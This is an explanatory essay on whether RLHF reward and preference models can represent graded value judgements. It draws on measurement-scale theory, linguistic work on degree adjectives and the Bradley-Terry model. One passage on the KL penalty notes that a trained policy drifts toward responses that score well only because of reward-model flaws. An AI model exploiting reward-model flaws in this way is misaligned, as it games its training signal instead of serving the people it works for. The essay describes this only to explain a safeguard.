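# Whether AI reward and preference models can represent graded value judgements

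## Reward models, preference models and the kinds of value judgement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, which stands in for how good people would find the response. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both kinds to train for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most of the feedback records only which of two responses someone picked, though people's judgements are usually more finely graded than that.

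Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short message to a colleague whose father has died, and gets three answers. Answer A is two plain, kind sentences. Answer B is the same two sentences with a spelling mistake. Answer C is longer, quotes a line of poetry and offers to take over the colleague's meetings. A person reading them might say:

- "A is good."
- "A is better than B."
- "A is slightly better than B."
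- "C is very good."
- "C is twice as good as B."
- "Neither A nor C is better, and they aren't equally good either."

An absolute judgement evaluates one thing by itself ("A is good"), while a comparative judgement evaluates it against another ("A is better than B"). Either kind is degree-modified if a word such as "slightly", "very" or "twice" specifies the degree, as in "very good" or "slightly better". A graded judgement is any judgement that is comparative or degree-modified, which excludes only plain approval and disapproval. The last remark on the list treats A and C as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

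A reward model would give the three answers three scores, say 1.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 2.0 for C. These scores are consistent with "A is better than B". It is unclear whether a gap of 0.3 amounts to "slightly", or whether 1.2 is high enough for "good". C's score is a bit more than twice B's, but that ratio is meaningless until someone establishes what a score of zero stands for. The scores also contradict the last remark, since 2.0 is larger than 1.2. Which of these judgements can reward models represent, which do they learn from the data developers usually give them, and what further structure would the others need?

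### How developers build and use a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They train it further on prompts paired with good human-written responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they build a reward model from people's comparisons of responses and use it to train the language model.

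Engineers usually build a reward model from a copy of a language model. They replace the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a small layer that has a single output. In LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, the internal state at the end of a response is a list of 4,096 numbers. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

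Training then needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with an annotator picking one from each pair. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on language models, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model's response was just "Jacob Zuma". Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The training software scores both responses and adjusts the weights so that the chosen one's score rises relative to the rejected one's. This follows the standard Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their scores.

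Only the choice enters this calculation. The training record is the same whether the annotator thought the Zuma answer worthless and the other excellent, or disliked both and found the other slightly less bad. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative, and that sometimes every response offered is wrong.

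Annotators routinely give grades from 1 to 5, and some current systems depend on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a reason to collect comparisons instead: people can reliably tell which of two responses is better, but have no meaningful way to put a number on a paragraph. The claim about numbers is too strong as stated. Studies of annotators are needed to find out how much their grades mean and whether two annotators mean the same thing by a 4.

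A trained reward model returns a score for any text, finished or not. The Interconnects blog post *Why reward models are key for alignment*, from early 2024, shows an off-the-shelf reward model giving 2.305 to "I love to walk the dog" and −0.385 to "I love to walk". The scores have no unit and no threshold above which a text counts as "good".

The policy is the AI model that produces responses and that developers train against the reward. It generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring responses more probable. If this goes on without a brake, the policy drifts towards responses that score well only because the reward model has flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

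$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the first term is the average reward that the policy $\pi$ receives. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the earlier step, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. An average depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so this step already treats the differences between scores as meaningful.

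### What annotators record

The most common form of feedback is a choice between two responses, but interfaces vary. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, distinguishes ratings, which score one response on its own (4 out of 5, for example), from rankings, which compare responses. Some products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, lets them declare a tie. Many annotation projects use a scale to record how much better one response is than the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie.

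An annotator who marks one of these scales records a degree-modified comparison, very close to "A is slightly better than B". But training seldom uses the degree. Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, and that Anthropic did this with its eight-point scale. So if a reward model doesn't represent "slightly", the reason may be that annotators weren't asked for the degree, or that developers discarded it before training.

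### Other kinds of model and signal

A preference model can compare two responses without scoring each one separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a number $p$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. The only constraint is that swapping the responses must turn $p$ into $1-p$. Such a model can represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. If one person ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. If engineers instead build the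 pairwise model as a difference between the two responses' scores, it becomes an ordinary reward model again, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) sets out.

An output of 0.9 from a preference model means that nine people in ten would choose the first response. It doesn't measure preference strength, which is how much better people judge one response to be. All nine might think the first response is only slightly better. People can also be closely divided even when each has a strong preference.

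A policy can learn directly from pairwise verdicts. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose responses their preference model favours over those of any rival policy, a Nash equilibrium in game theory. A simpler method converts the verdicts into a number for each response. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a fixed language model compares responses to the same prompt two at a time on a single criterion, and each response's reward for that criterion is the share of the other responses it beats. With four responses, one that beats the other three, even narrowly, gets 1. The same response would get 0 if the other three were better, so the reward doesn't measure how good a response is by itself.

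Pass/fail signals rate each response on its own instead of comparing it with another. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and process reward models, which label each step of a piece of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome model's score of 0.9 means that a proof is 90% likely to be correct, not that it is mostly correct. Developers can also reduce a comparison to pass/fail. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the training of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, which applies this kind of rule wherever a reference answer exists. A response receives 1 if a judging model rates it at least as good as the reference answer and 0 if it rates it worse, so a slightly better response receives the same reward as a far better one.

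The newest kind of grader is a language model that writes its verdict in words or digits. Researchers call it a generative reward model, or a language-model judge when they only prompt it and do no special training. What it produces depends on the request. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes several designs:

- One asks whether a response is "good" and uses the log-probability of the word "YES" as the score. That is the judge's probability for the plain absolute judgement, and a merely decent answer could get a higher one than a brilliant answer with an odd format.
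- Another asks for a whole number from 1 to 10, and records a 5 if three attempts produce no usable number.
- A third asks for a ranking of four responses and converts the places into 4, 3, 2 and 1, which makes all the steps equal by decree.

NVIDIA's design comes closer to covering the kinds of value judgement people express, because its output includes an absolute grade, a comparison and the degree of difference. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge describes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then grades each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then compares them on a scale from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trains the judge on human labels in the same format. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge of this type to train a policy, running it on every pair of responses to a prompt.

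Ordinary reward models are still in use. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes the single-number model as the standard interface in RLHF, but criticizes it for reducing mixed preferences to one figure. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that several large Chinese models were trained with written criteria, and that one of them, DeepSeek-V4, was also trained with a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. It adds that companies only partly document these practices, so it is hard to know how common each approach is.

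### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All these systems produce numbers, and numbers can carry more or less information. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard way of telling how much, which is to sort scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
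| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The hardness scale for minerals, for example, runs from 1 to 10 and ranks minerals by which can scratch which, so a geologist could replace the 10 with 1,000 without losing any information.

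Temperature shows what an interval scale adds. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 60 °C and 30 °C become 140 °F and 86 °F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Length has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and a board twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

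Grades on a form may not be evenly spaced. According to the encyclopedia entry, when people mark from 1 to 7 how far they agree with a statement, there is no reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. The same doubt applies to a helpfulness grade from 1 to 5. This matters for policy training, which routinely takes averages. Stevens thought that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal numbers, though he conceded that researchers who do so often get useful results.

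### Could a number carry it, do the data fix it, does training use it?

Discussions of reward models often conflate three questions about each judgement on the list: whether a number or some arrangement of numbers could represent the judgement, whether the training data determine that number, and whether later training uses it.

Measurement theory has long kept the first two apart. *Measurement Theory and Engineering* separates showing that some numbers have the same structure as the things measured from finding the scale type, that is, how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers. For a reward model, the data fix less than in the textbook case, because only the relations that annotators recorded count. A person can hold a definite view that no label contains. The question of use does not really arise for a thermometer, because nothing more is required of it once somebody reads it.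 A reward is an input to another calculation, which may ignore some of the information in the number or rely on information the number does not contain.

A number can represent the judgement "A is good" if there is a threshold, a point on the scale above which "good" applies. Pairwise choices do not determine where the scores lie relative to a threshold, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged, as both Liu and colleagues and Lambert note. The training objective above doesn't need a threshold either, since adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's average by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. A developer can therefore run the whole pipeline successfully with a reward model whose scale has no threshold for "good".

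A small gap between two scores can represent the judgement "A is slightly better than B". With binary labels, the size of the gap comes from how often people choose A over B, which may or may not track how much better they think A is. Training uses the gap either way. Suppose a change to the policy raises the score on one prompt from 0 to 3 and lowers the score on another from 5 to 3. The average rises from 2.5 to 3, so, leaving the penalty aside, training pushes towards the change. If we relabel the 5 as 9, the order of the scores stays the same, but the average now falls from 4.5 to 3 and training pushes away from the change. Someone who knew only the order of the scores would have no reason to prefer either result. Interconnects called the gradations in a scalar reward "a huge performance win" for reinforcement learning. They may well be, but that doesn't show whether they match anyone's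 sense of how much better one answer is.

A single score per answer cannot express the judgement that neither A nor C is better and that they are not equally good, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Most feedback forms have no option for this judgement either. On a five-point comparison scale, an annotator who holds it can choose "tie", but that is a different judgement, and on an eight-point scale the annotator has to pick one answer as better.

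## What words such as "good", "much better" and "twice as good" require

Linguists have studied words of degree closely since the 1970s, mostly using "tall" and "expensive" as examples. Most now favour the degree account, which, like a reward model, gives each thing a position on a scale. Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, defines a scale as a set of degrees, an ordering of those degrees and a dimension, such as height or beauty. A measure function maps each thing to its degree. The definition doesn't require a unit or even numerical degrees. We can therefore state what "much better" means first, and then ask how much structure its scale needs.

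### The degree account

A plain adjective such as "good" requires a threshold. Kennedy (1999), in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions*, gives the example "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive". This is true in a conversation about everything that costs money, but false in one about missions to other planets, because Pathfinder was unusually cheap for such a mission. The cost is the same in both conversations, but the standard for "expensive" differs. On this account, "x is good" means that x's degree of goodness is at least as high as the standard set by the context, and "good" is vague because it is uncertain where that standard lies.

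"Better" compares two degrees of goodness, so it needs no threshold for what counts as good. "Slightly better" and "much better" also put bounds on the difference between the degrees, in a formulation that Rast (2024) gives and then questions in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*. "Very good" requires a higher threshold than "good". One common way to find it is to consider only the things that already count as good and ask which of them are good compared with the rest.

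In the earlier example of three condolence messages, A is plain and kind, B is A with a spelling mistake, and C is longer and includes an offer of help. This example assumes that the true degree of goodness $d(x)$ is 6 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. The threshold for "good" is $\theta = 5.5$ and the threshold for "very good" is $\theta^{+} = 9$. A difference below $s = 2$ is slight, and a difference above $m = 3$ is large. These values give the following judgements.

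| Judgement | Condition | With these degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A is good | $d(A) \ge \theta$ | 6 ≥ 5.5 |
| C is very good | $d(C) \ge \theta^{+}$ | 10 ≥ 9 |
| A is better than B | $d(A) > d(B)$ | 6 > 5 |
| A is slightly better than B | $0 < d(A) - d(B) < s$ | 0 < 1 < 2 |
| C is much better than A | $d(C) - d(A) > m$ | 4 > 3 |
| C is twice as good as B | $d(C) = 2\,d(B)$ | 10 = 2 × 5 |

B, at 5, is not good, but it isn't necessarily bad. Sode (2018), in *good as a predicate of worlds*, adopts an analysis by the linguist Arnim von Stechow in which the standard is a range on the scale instead of a point. People whose height falls within this neutral range are neither tall nor short. If the neutral range for condolence messages ran from 4 to 5.5, B would be neither good nor bad. A form that offers only a thumbs up and a thumbs down would force an annotator to rate it as one or the other.

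We can test what each judgement requires by changing the numbers but keeping their order. Let B be 1, A be 9 and C be 10. "A is good" and "B is not good" are still true if the threshold for "good" moves to, say, 5, and "C is very good" is still true if its threshold moves to 9.5. Judgements of "better" also stay true. But no bounds for "slightly" and "much" can keep both "A is slightly better than B" and "C is much better than A" true, because a gap of 8 would have to count as slight and a gap of 1 as large. So "good" and "very good" require an order and a threshold but not measurable differences, while "slightly better" and "much better" require more than an order and a threshold.

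Adding 10 to each of the original degrees gives 16, 15 and 20. The differences are unchanged, so "slightly better" and "much better" still apply, but "twice as good" no longer does, because 20 is not twice 15.

Grading systems show that thresholds are usable without distances between grades. *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) compares "good" with the letter grades in American education, which form a scale of five ranked values, and with pass/fail, which has two. A teacher can award a B without deciding whether the step from C to B equals the step from B to A. Sode also needs only an order to define "good" in sentences such as "it is good if the cat is fat". The order ranks possible states of the world, and a state counts as good if it is at least as good as every state in the neutral group.

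An older rival theory uses no degrees. In the early 1980s Ewan Klein proposed that "large" sorts things into the large, the not large and a doubtful middle, with the lines falling in different places depending on context. "Jupiter is larger than Saturn" then means that some way of drawing the line, consistent with the order of the planets by size, counts Jupiter as large and Saturn as not large. "Very" is another way of drawing the line. Kennedy argues that Klein's theory can't explain why sentences such as "A Volvo is safer than a Fiat is dangerous" either sound wrong or are heard as comparing how far each thing lies from its own standard, as in "The Cubs are as old as the White Sox are young", and that degrees can. Solt regards the wider debate as open. Even if Kennedy is right about the grammar, Klein's construction shows that plain "good" and "better" don't require numbers.

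### The dispute over the scale of "good"

There are three competing views on what type of scale phrases such as "much better" and "twice as good" imply. The linguist Daniel Lassiter, in a 2017 book that Soria-Ruiz and Rast both discuss, argues for an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but zero is arbitrary. Soria-Ruiz, in *Value and Scale* (2021), argues for something between an interval and a ratio scale. Rast denies that "better" has any one type of scale.

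Lassiter and Soria-Ruiz both start by rejecting the idea that value judgements only rank options. A person can say that volunteering is better than donating, but not much better. If only order counted, any numbers with volunteering on top would represent the facts equally well, including numbers that put it far ahead, so nothing would distinguish "better" from "much better".

Lassiter's argument against a ratio scale is based on how values combine. When two sticks are laid end to end, their lengths add up, but when two bowls of water are mixed, the resulting temperature is somewhere between the original two. Suppose that in a card game, drawing a spade is at least as good as drawing a heart or drawing a diamond. It seems to follow that drawing a spade is at least as good as drawing a red card. If the values of the two red suits added up, this could fail. With a spade worth 5 and each red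 suit worth 4, a red card would be worth 8. If the values average out, a red card is worth 4 and the inference holds. *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*, which sets out Lassiter's position, likens comparisons about what ought to be to "hot" rather than "heavy". It proposes to analyse them by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

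Soria-Ruiz accepts this for states of affairs ("it is good that...") but rejects it for things. Car *a* may be at least as good as car *b* and at least as good as car *c*, yet *b* and *c* together may be worth more than *a*. The sentence "You have to be better, but not twice as good as Concha" also makes sense, so by the reasoning that ruled out a bare order, "good" must have more than an interval scale. Yet "1.38 times as good" sounds absurd, though "1.38 times as tall" is fine. Solt had noticed the same contrast with "2.14 times as beautiful" and observed that it matches no standard distinction in measurement theory.

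Lassiter explains "twice as good" as an exaggerated way to say "much better", which would account for why "exactly twice as good" sounds odd. Soria-Ruiz replies that "twice as hot" should then be just as acceptable, and it isn't. This reply is shaky because Rast finds "two times hotter this month" unobjectionable in casual talk among people who all have Celsius in mind, and Soria-Ruiz concedes that some speakers accept such sentences. Soria-Ruiz's search of a large collection of American English also gives Lassiter some support. It found 113 uses of "twice as good", 63 of "a thousand times better" and only 18 of "five times better", and "a thousand times" would be unlikely to outnumber "five times" if people were reporting measurements.

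Based on this evidence, Soria-Ruiz proposes that "good" has a "round" ratio scale, which preserves ratios only approximately. On an ordinary ratio scale, any two correct sets of numbers differ by a single factor, but on a round one the factor may vary slightly from thing to thing. Each number has a halo of values that people treat as near enough, and round numbers have wider halos. Soria-Ruiz lets the halo of 2 run from 1.9 to 2.1, a width of 0.2. If one set of numbers gives $x$ a 2 and $y$ a 1, a second set that gives them 4.1 and 2 is also acceptable, because its factors are 2.05 and 2, which differ by less than 0.2. A third set that gives them 6 and 2 is not acceptable, because its factors are 3 and 2. On this account, the scale of "good" supports "twice as good" but is too coarse for "1.38 times as good".

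The definition has a technical fault: whether a set passes the test depends on the unit. If 4.1 and 2 are written in hundredths, as 410 and 200, the factors become 205 and 200, which are 5 apart, and the set fails. Stating the tolerance as a percentage would probably fix this. It is harder to explain why value should be approximate in this way. Soria-Ruiz suggests that each person may have an exact scale that others can't check, or that human perception of magnitudes is itself imprecise. If the first suggestion is right, one annotator's "twice as good" could be exact even though the pooled labels of many annotators were only rough.

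The car example also doesn't establish a ratio scale. It shows that joining two things can raise their value, but Soria-Ruiz's definition requires the values to add up exactly every time. Chatbot responses don't meet this requirement, since pasting two good condolence messages together usually produces a worse one. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, had already used a failure of this kind to argue against ratio scales for moral words. Making someone run in the heat is cruel, and so is making them run in the rain, but making them run in both at once isn't twice as cruel, and the run might even be pleasant.

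A scale can also be established without joining things. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value*, the abstract of a philosophy talk at Oxford, rejects joining as a model for value and distinguishes two others, one based on decisions and one on comparing differences. The first typically uses gambles. If somebody is indifferent between getting A for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of B, then A lies a fifth of the way from B to C, as it does when B, A and C have degrees 5, 6 and 10. Choices like this can fix the relative size of differences, but they don't provide a zero.

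### Why Rast denies a common scale

Rast thinks it is backwards to infer how value is structured from how people talk. "Twice as good" makes literal sense only if the things being compared already have a ratio scale, which depends on what they are. Money has one, and in a running contest it can even make sense to call John 1.38 times better than Bob for running 1.38 times faster. But nobody should accept "Democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy", even if the number is changed to 2 or 10. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, but "three times better" could only be a figure of speech.

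Most real comparisons mix dimensions of different kinds. Rast's example is a person choosing bathroom tiles by price, looks, and how easy they are to get and replace. Price has a ratio scale, while looks may allow only a ranking.

Rast sets out a practical argument for the other side before rejecting it. Suppose a cautious person can have $800 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. If the value of money to this person is the square root of the sum, the certain option is worth √800 ≈ 28.3 and the gamble 0.5 × √2000 ≈ 22.4, so the person takes the $800. Squaring all the values keeps their order, but now the certain option is worth 800 and the gamble 1,000, so the person takes the gamble. Weighing values by probabilities therefore requires more than an order. Rast answers that needing a richer scale is not evidence that one exists. That seems right, and it holds for the averaging in policy training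 too. Consistent choices among gambles would be better evidence of such a scale. Rast accepts that methods exist for eliciting these numbers, but doubts whether they reveal intensities that people already had in mind.

Rast acknowledges that, on this view, if some dimensions have only a ranking and others have measurable amounts, there is no justified way to combine them into one overall value without losing information. A reward model that gives a single score for accuracy, tone and length combines these dimensions whether or not doing so is justified.

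### Ranks in place of degrees

The most original part of Rast's case is a demonstration that "twice as good" and "much better" can have a meaning on an ordinal scale. Give the worst item in a set 1, the next 2, and so on up. These are Borda scores, after the mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, who worked on voting. If a buyer ranks four phones from *a* down to *d*, then *a* scores 4 and *c* scores 2, and *a* is twice as good as *c*. For "much better", Rast divides the scores by the number of items $n$ and sets a threshold $k$:

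$$\frac{B(x)}{n} - \frac{B(y)}{n} \;\ge\; k$$

Rast's example has seven items, from *a* (the best, scored 7) to *g* (the worst, scored 1), and $k = 0.3$. Item *a* is much better than *e*, because 7/7 − 3/7 is about 0.57, which is above $k$. Item *c* is better than *e* but not much better, because 5/7 − 3/7 is about 0.29, which is below $k$.

Adding one item between *c* and *e*, even an exact copy of *d*, makes *c* much better than *e*, though neither has changed. There are now eight items, *c* scores 6 and *e* still scores 3, so the gap is 3/8, or 0.375. Additions elsewhere have the opposite effect. Putting seven dreadful items below *g* shrinks the gap between *a* and *e* from 4/7 to 4/14, about 0.29, so *a* is no longer much better than *e*.

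Rast could reply that "much" depends on context. A shopper who has looked at forty phones may notice differences that escape a shopper who has looked at three. The degree account allows for that too, since the bound $m$ can vary with context while the degrees stay the same. Adjusting $k$ doesn't give the rank account the same freedom. The three condolence messages have ranks 1, 2 and 3, so B is as far below A as A is below C. Whatever the value of $k$, A is much better than B if and only if C is much better than A. Nobody could then consistently hold that a spelling mistake makes a slight difference and an offer of help a large one. With only two answers, which is the usual case in preference labelling, the better one always leads by 1/2, so either every better answer is much better or none is.

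So the rank-based definition records an item's position in the comparison set but not how much better it is than the others, as with the win-counting rewards in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. It also doesn't explain the oddness of "1.38 times as good" as well as Rast suggests, because the ratio of two whole-number ranks can be a fraction. Under this definition, the top item in a ranking of eighteen has score 18, so it is 18/13, or about 1.38, times as good as the item with score 13.

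Even so, Rast's demonstration refutes the quick argument that because people say *much better*, value has an interval scale. A stronger argument would rest on how people label isolated pairs. If they consistently call some pairs slightly different and others very different, when the set contains no other items to count, they can't be reporting ranks.

### Moral words, and "better" without "good"

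Moral adjectives fit the degree account only with some adjustments. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz find that these adjectives mostly behave like "tall", in that an act can be ethical even though it could have been more ethical. But the thresholds for moral adjectives are unusually rigid. "Tall for a five-year-old" lowers the threshold for "tall", but "generous for a miser" sounds odd and suggests that the act wasn't really generous. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz suggest that whether an act is despicable depends on the values of the person judging it, not on which other acts that person has in mind. If so, a threshold that moves with the other responses being compared might suit "well written" but not "cruel".

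Degree words can also indicate in how many respects these adjectives apply, rather than how strongly. "Perfectly ethical" roughly means ethical in every respect, and "slightly unethical" means unethical in some respect. An annotator who calls a response slightly unethical may have one definite fault in mind, which could be serious. To represent this reading, a model needs a threshold on each of several dimensions, and a low overall score isn't enough.

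In the degree account, "better" can't imply "good", because the condition for "better" contains no threshold. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, gives the example that burning a thumb is better than burning a whole hand, but still bad. Moral comparatives follow the same pattern, at least when the words are positive. Someone can call animal testing for science more ethical than animal testing for cosmetics while thinking both unethical. But calling one act "more despicable" than another does suggest that both are despicable, and the linguist Manfred Bierwisch noticed something similar with the German words for "better" and "worse". Faroldi and Soria Ruiz take this to be a suggestion that a speaker can cancel, not part of the meaning. It could still affect annotators, since "Which answer is worse?" suggests that both are bad in a way that "Which answer is better?"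 doesn't.

Rønnow-Rasmussen then explores a more radical hypothesis, that one thing can be better than another when neither has any value. Suppose that the present state of affairs is neither good nor bad, and that any change would be an improvement unless it led to something bad. A change to another valueless state would then be better, though neither state is good or bad. The obvious objection is that the example must contain some value after all, perhaps in the act of changing. Another is that "more good" is misleading where nothing is good, just as "less blue" is misleading about two things with no blue in them.

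Rønnow-Rasmussen leans towards the radical view but does not claim to have settled the matter. The example is strange, and its premise that staying put is worse seems to assume the conclusion. If the hypothesis were true, though, some comparisons would not come from two separate amounts of value. A preference model that compares responses directly would then represent these judgements more closely than a reward model that scores each response and subtracts one score from the other.

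### The weakest structure for each judgement

An interval scale is more than enough for "slightly better" and "much better". If A rises from 6 to 6.5 in the earlier example, where the degrees were 5, 6 and 10, it leads B by 1.5, which is still slight, and trails C by 3.5, which is still large. Every verdict in the first table still holds, even though the relative sizes of the gaps have changed, which an interval scale would not permit. To use these words, people only need to sort gaps into small, middling and large, in a way that respects the order. For example, if C is much better than A, C must also be much better than anything below A. Lassiter reached the interval scale partly by ruling out the other familiar types of scale, but Faroldi and Soria Ruiz note that there are infinitely many types.

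The table lists the minimum that each form of judgement requires on the degree account. If someone rescales the numbers, any threshold or bound must be adjusted to match.

| Form of judgement | Weakest structure it needs |
|---|---|
| "A is better than B" | An order |
| "A is good" | An order and a threshold |
| "C is very good" | An order and a second, higher threshold |
| "B is neither good nor bad" | An order and a neutral zone |
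| "A is slightly better than B", "C is much better than A" | An order, and a sorting of gaps into small and large |
| "C beats A by more than A beats B" | An order of the gaps themselves |
| "C's lead over A is four times A's lead over B" | An interval scale |
| "C is twice as good as B", taken literally | A ratio scale (for Soria-Ruiz, an approximate one) |
| "C is twice as good as B", taken as Rast's ranks | An order and a fixed comparison set |
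| "This is slightly unethical", meaning in some respect | A threshold on each of several dimensions |
| "Neither is better, and they aren't equally good" | An order that leaves some pairs unranked |

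## What a score learned from pairwise choices can and cannot fix

People need a threshold on the scale to call an answer good, and meaningful differences between scores to call it slightly better than another. Most reward models learn only from pairwise choices, so whether their scores can support these judgements depends on how fully those choices determine the scores.

### From choices to scores

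The Bradley-Terry model gets from choices to scores through an assumption about error. In the derivation that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, every response has a true value, each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever response then looks better. Suppose the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The share of annotators who choose A over B is then

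$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r_A-r_B,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the software adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities and minimizes the total, so each recorded choice contributes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

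This is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2.

Suppose many people compare the three condolence messages (plain A, misspelt B and the longer C), and A beats B 73% of the time. A's score is then above B's by the log-odds, log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. If C beats A 88% of the time, C's score is about 2.0 above A's. C must then be about 3.0 above B, so the model predicts that C beats B 95% of the time. Comparing C with B directly tests the model, because the first two frequencies don't determine the third.

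Scores of 0 for B, 1 for A and 3 for C fit these choices. Scores of 100, 101 and 103 fit equally well, as do −10, −9 and −7, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. Three brilliant messages could produce the same choice frequencies as three offensive ones, and the model would fit the same scores to both sets.

### The missing zero

Statisticians usually settle this freedom by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) adds the condition that the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items, as they do in a football league. Reward-model data form separate groups because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and we could add a different constant to the scores in each group without changing the loss. So if a condolence message and a recipe both score 2,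 the choices give no reason to think them equally good. A trained network still gives both a definite score, since it uses the same weights for every prompt, but the relative level of the two groups comes from the network and its training settings.

Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within a prompt, and propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would put all the scores on one scale, leaving a single undetermined constant added to every score in the dataset. Scores would then be comparable across prompts, but the comparisons still wouldn't determine what score counts as "good".

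A comparison can set the zero point of a scale if one of the options has a known value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that collect reward step by step, so an empty sequence of steps has a total reward of exactly 0. Comparing a single step with the empty sequence shows whether the reward for that step is positive or negative. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be to ask whether a response is better than no response. That would fix a point on the scale, but probably one too low to mark "good". The kind message with a spelling mistake in the earlier example was not good, yet most people would prefer it to silence.

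### Why noise sets the unit

Pairwise choices also cannot fix the overall size of the gaps between scores. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the weights that determine reward from a temperature that represents how inconsistently a person chooses. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model removes this ambiguity by setting the scale of the noise to 1. In effect, the model measures every difference in value in units of the annotators' inconsistency.

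Three labellers may agree on how much better A is than B but differ in how consistently they pick it. If a hasty one picks A 62% of the time, an average one 73% and a careful one 88%, models trained on their separate labels would show score gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. A calculation by Sun and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell labellers' consistency from a real spread in quality. They assume that the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and work out what share of labels match the true order. In one case the share is 67.5%, and doubling either the labellers' consistency or the spread of the responses' values raises it to 77.8%.

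If the noise were the same for every pair, it would matter little, because it would only change the scale of the scores, like measuring in inches instead of centimetres. Xing (2026) proves this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* for annotators who attend equally well to every comparison. But attention varies, and Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. Both kinds can split annotators nearly evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model then gives both a score gap near zero.

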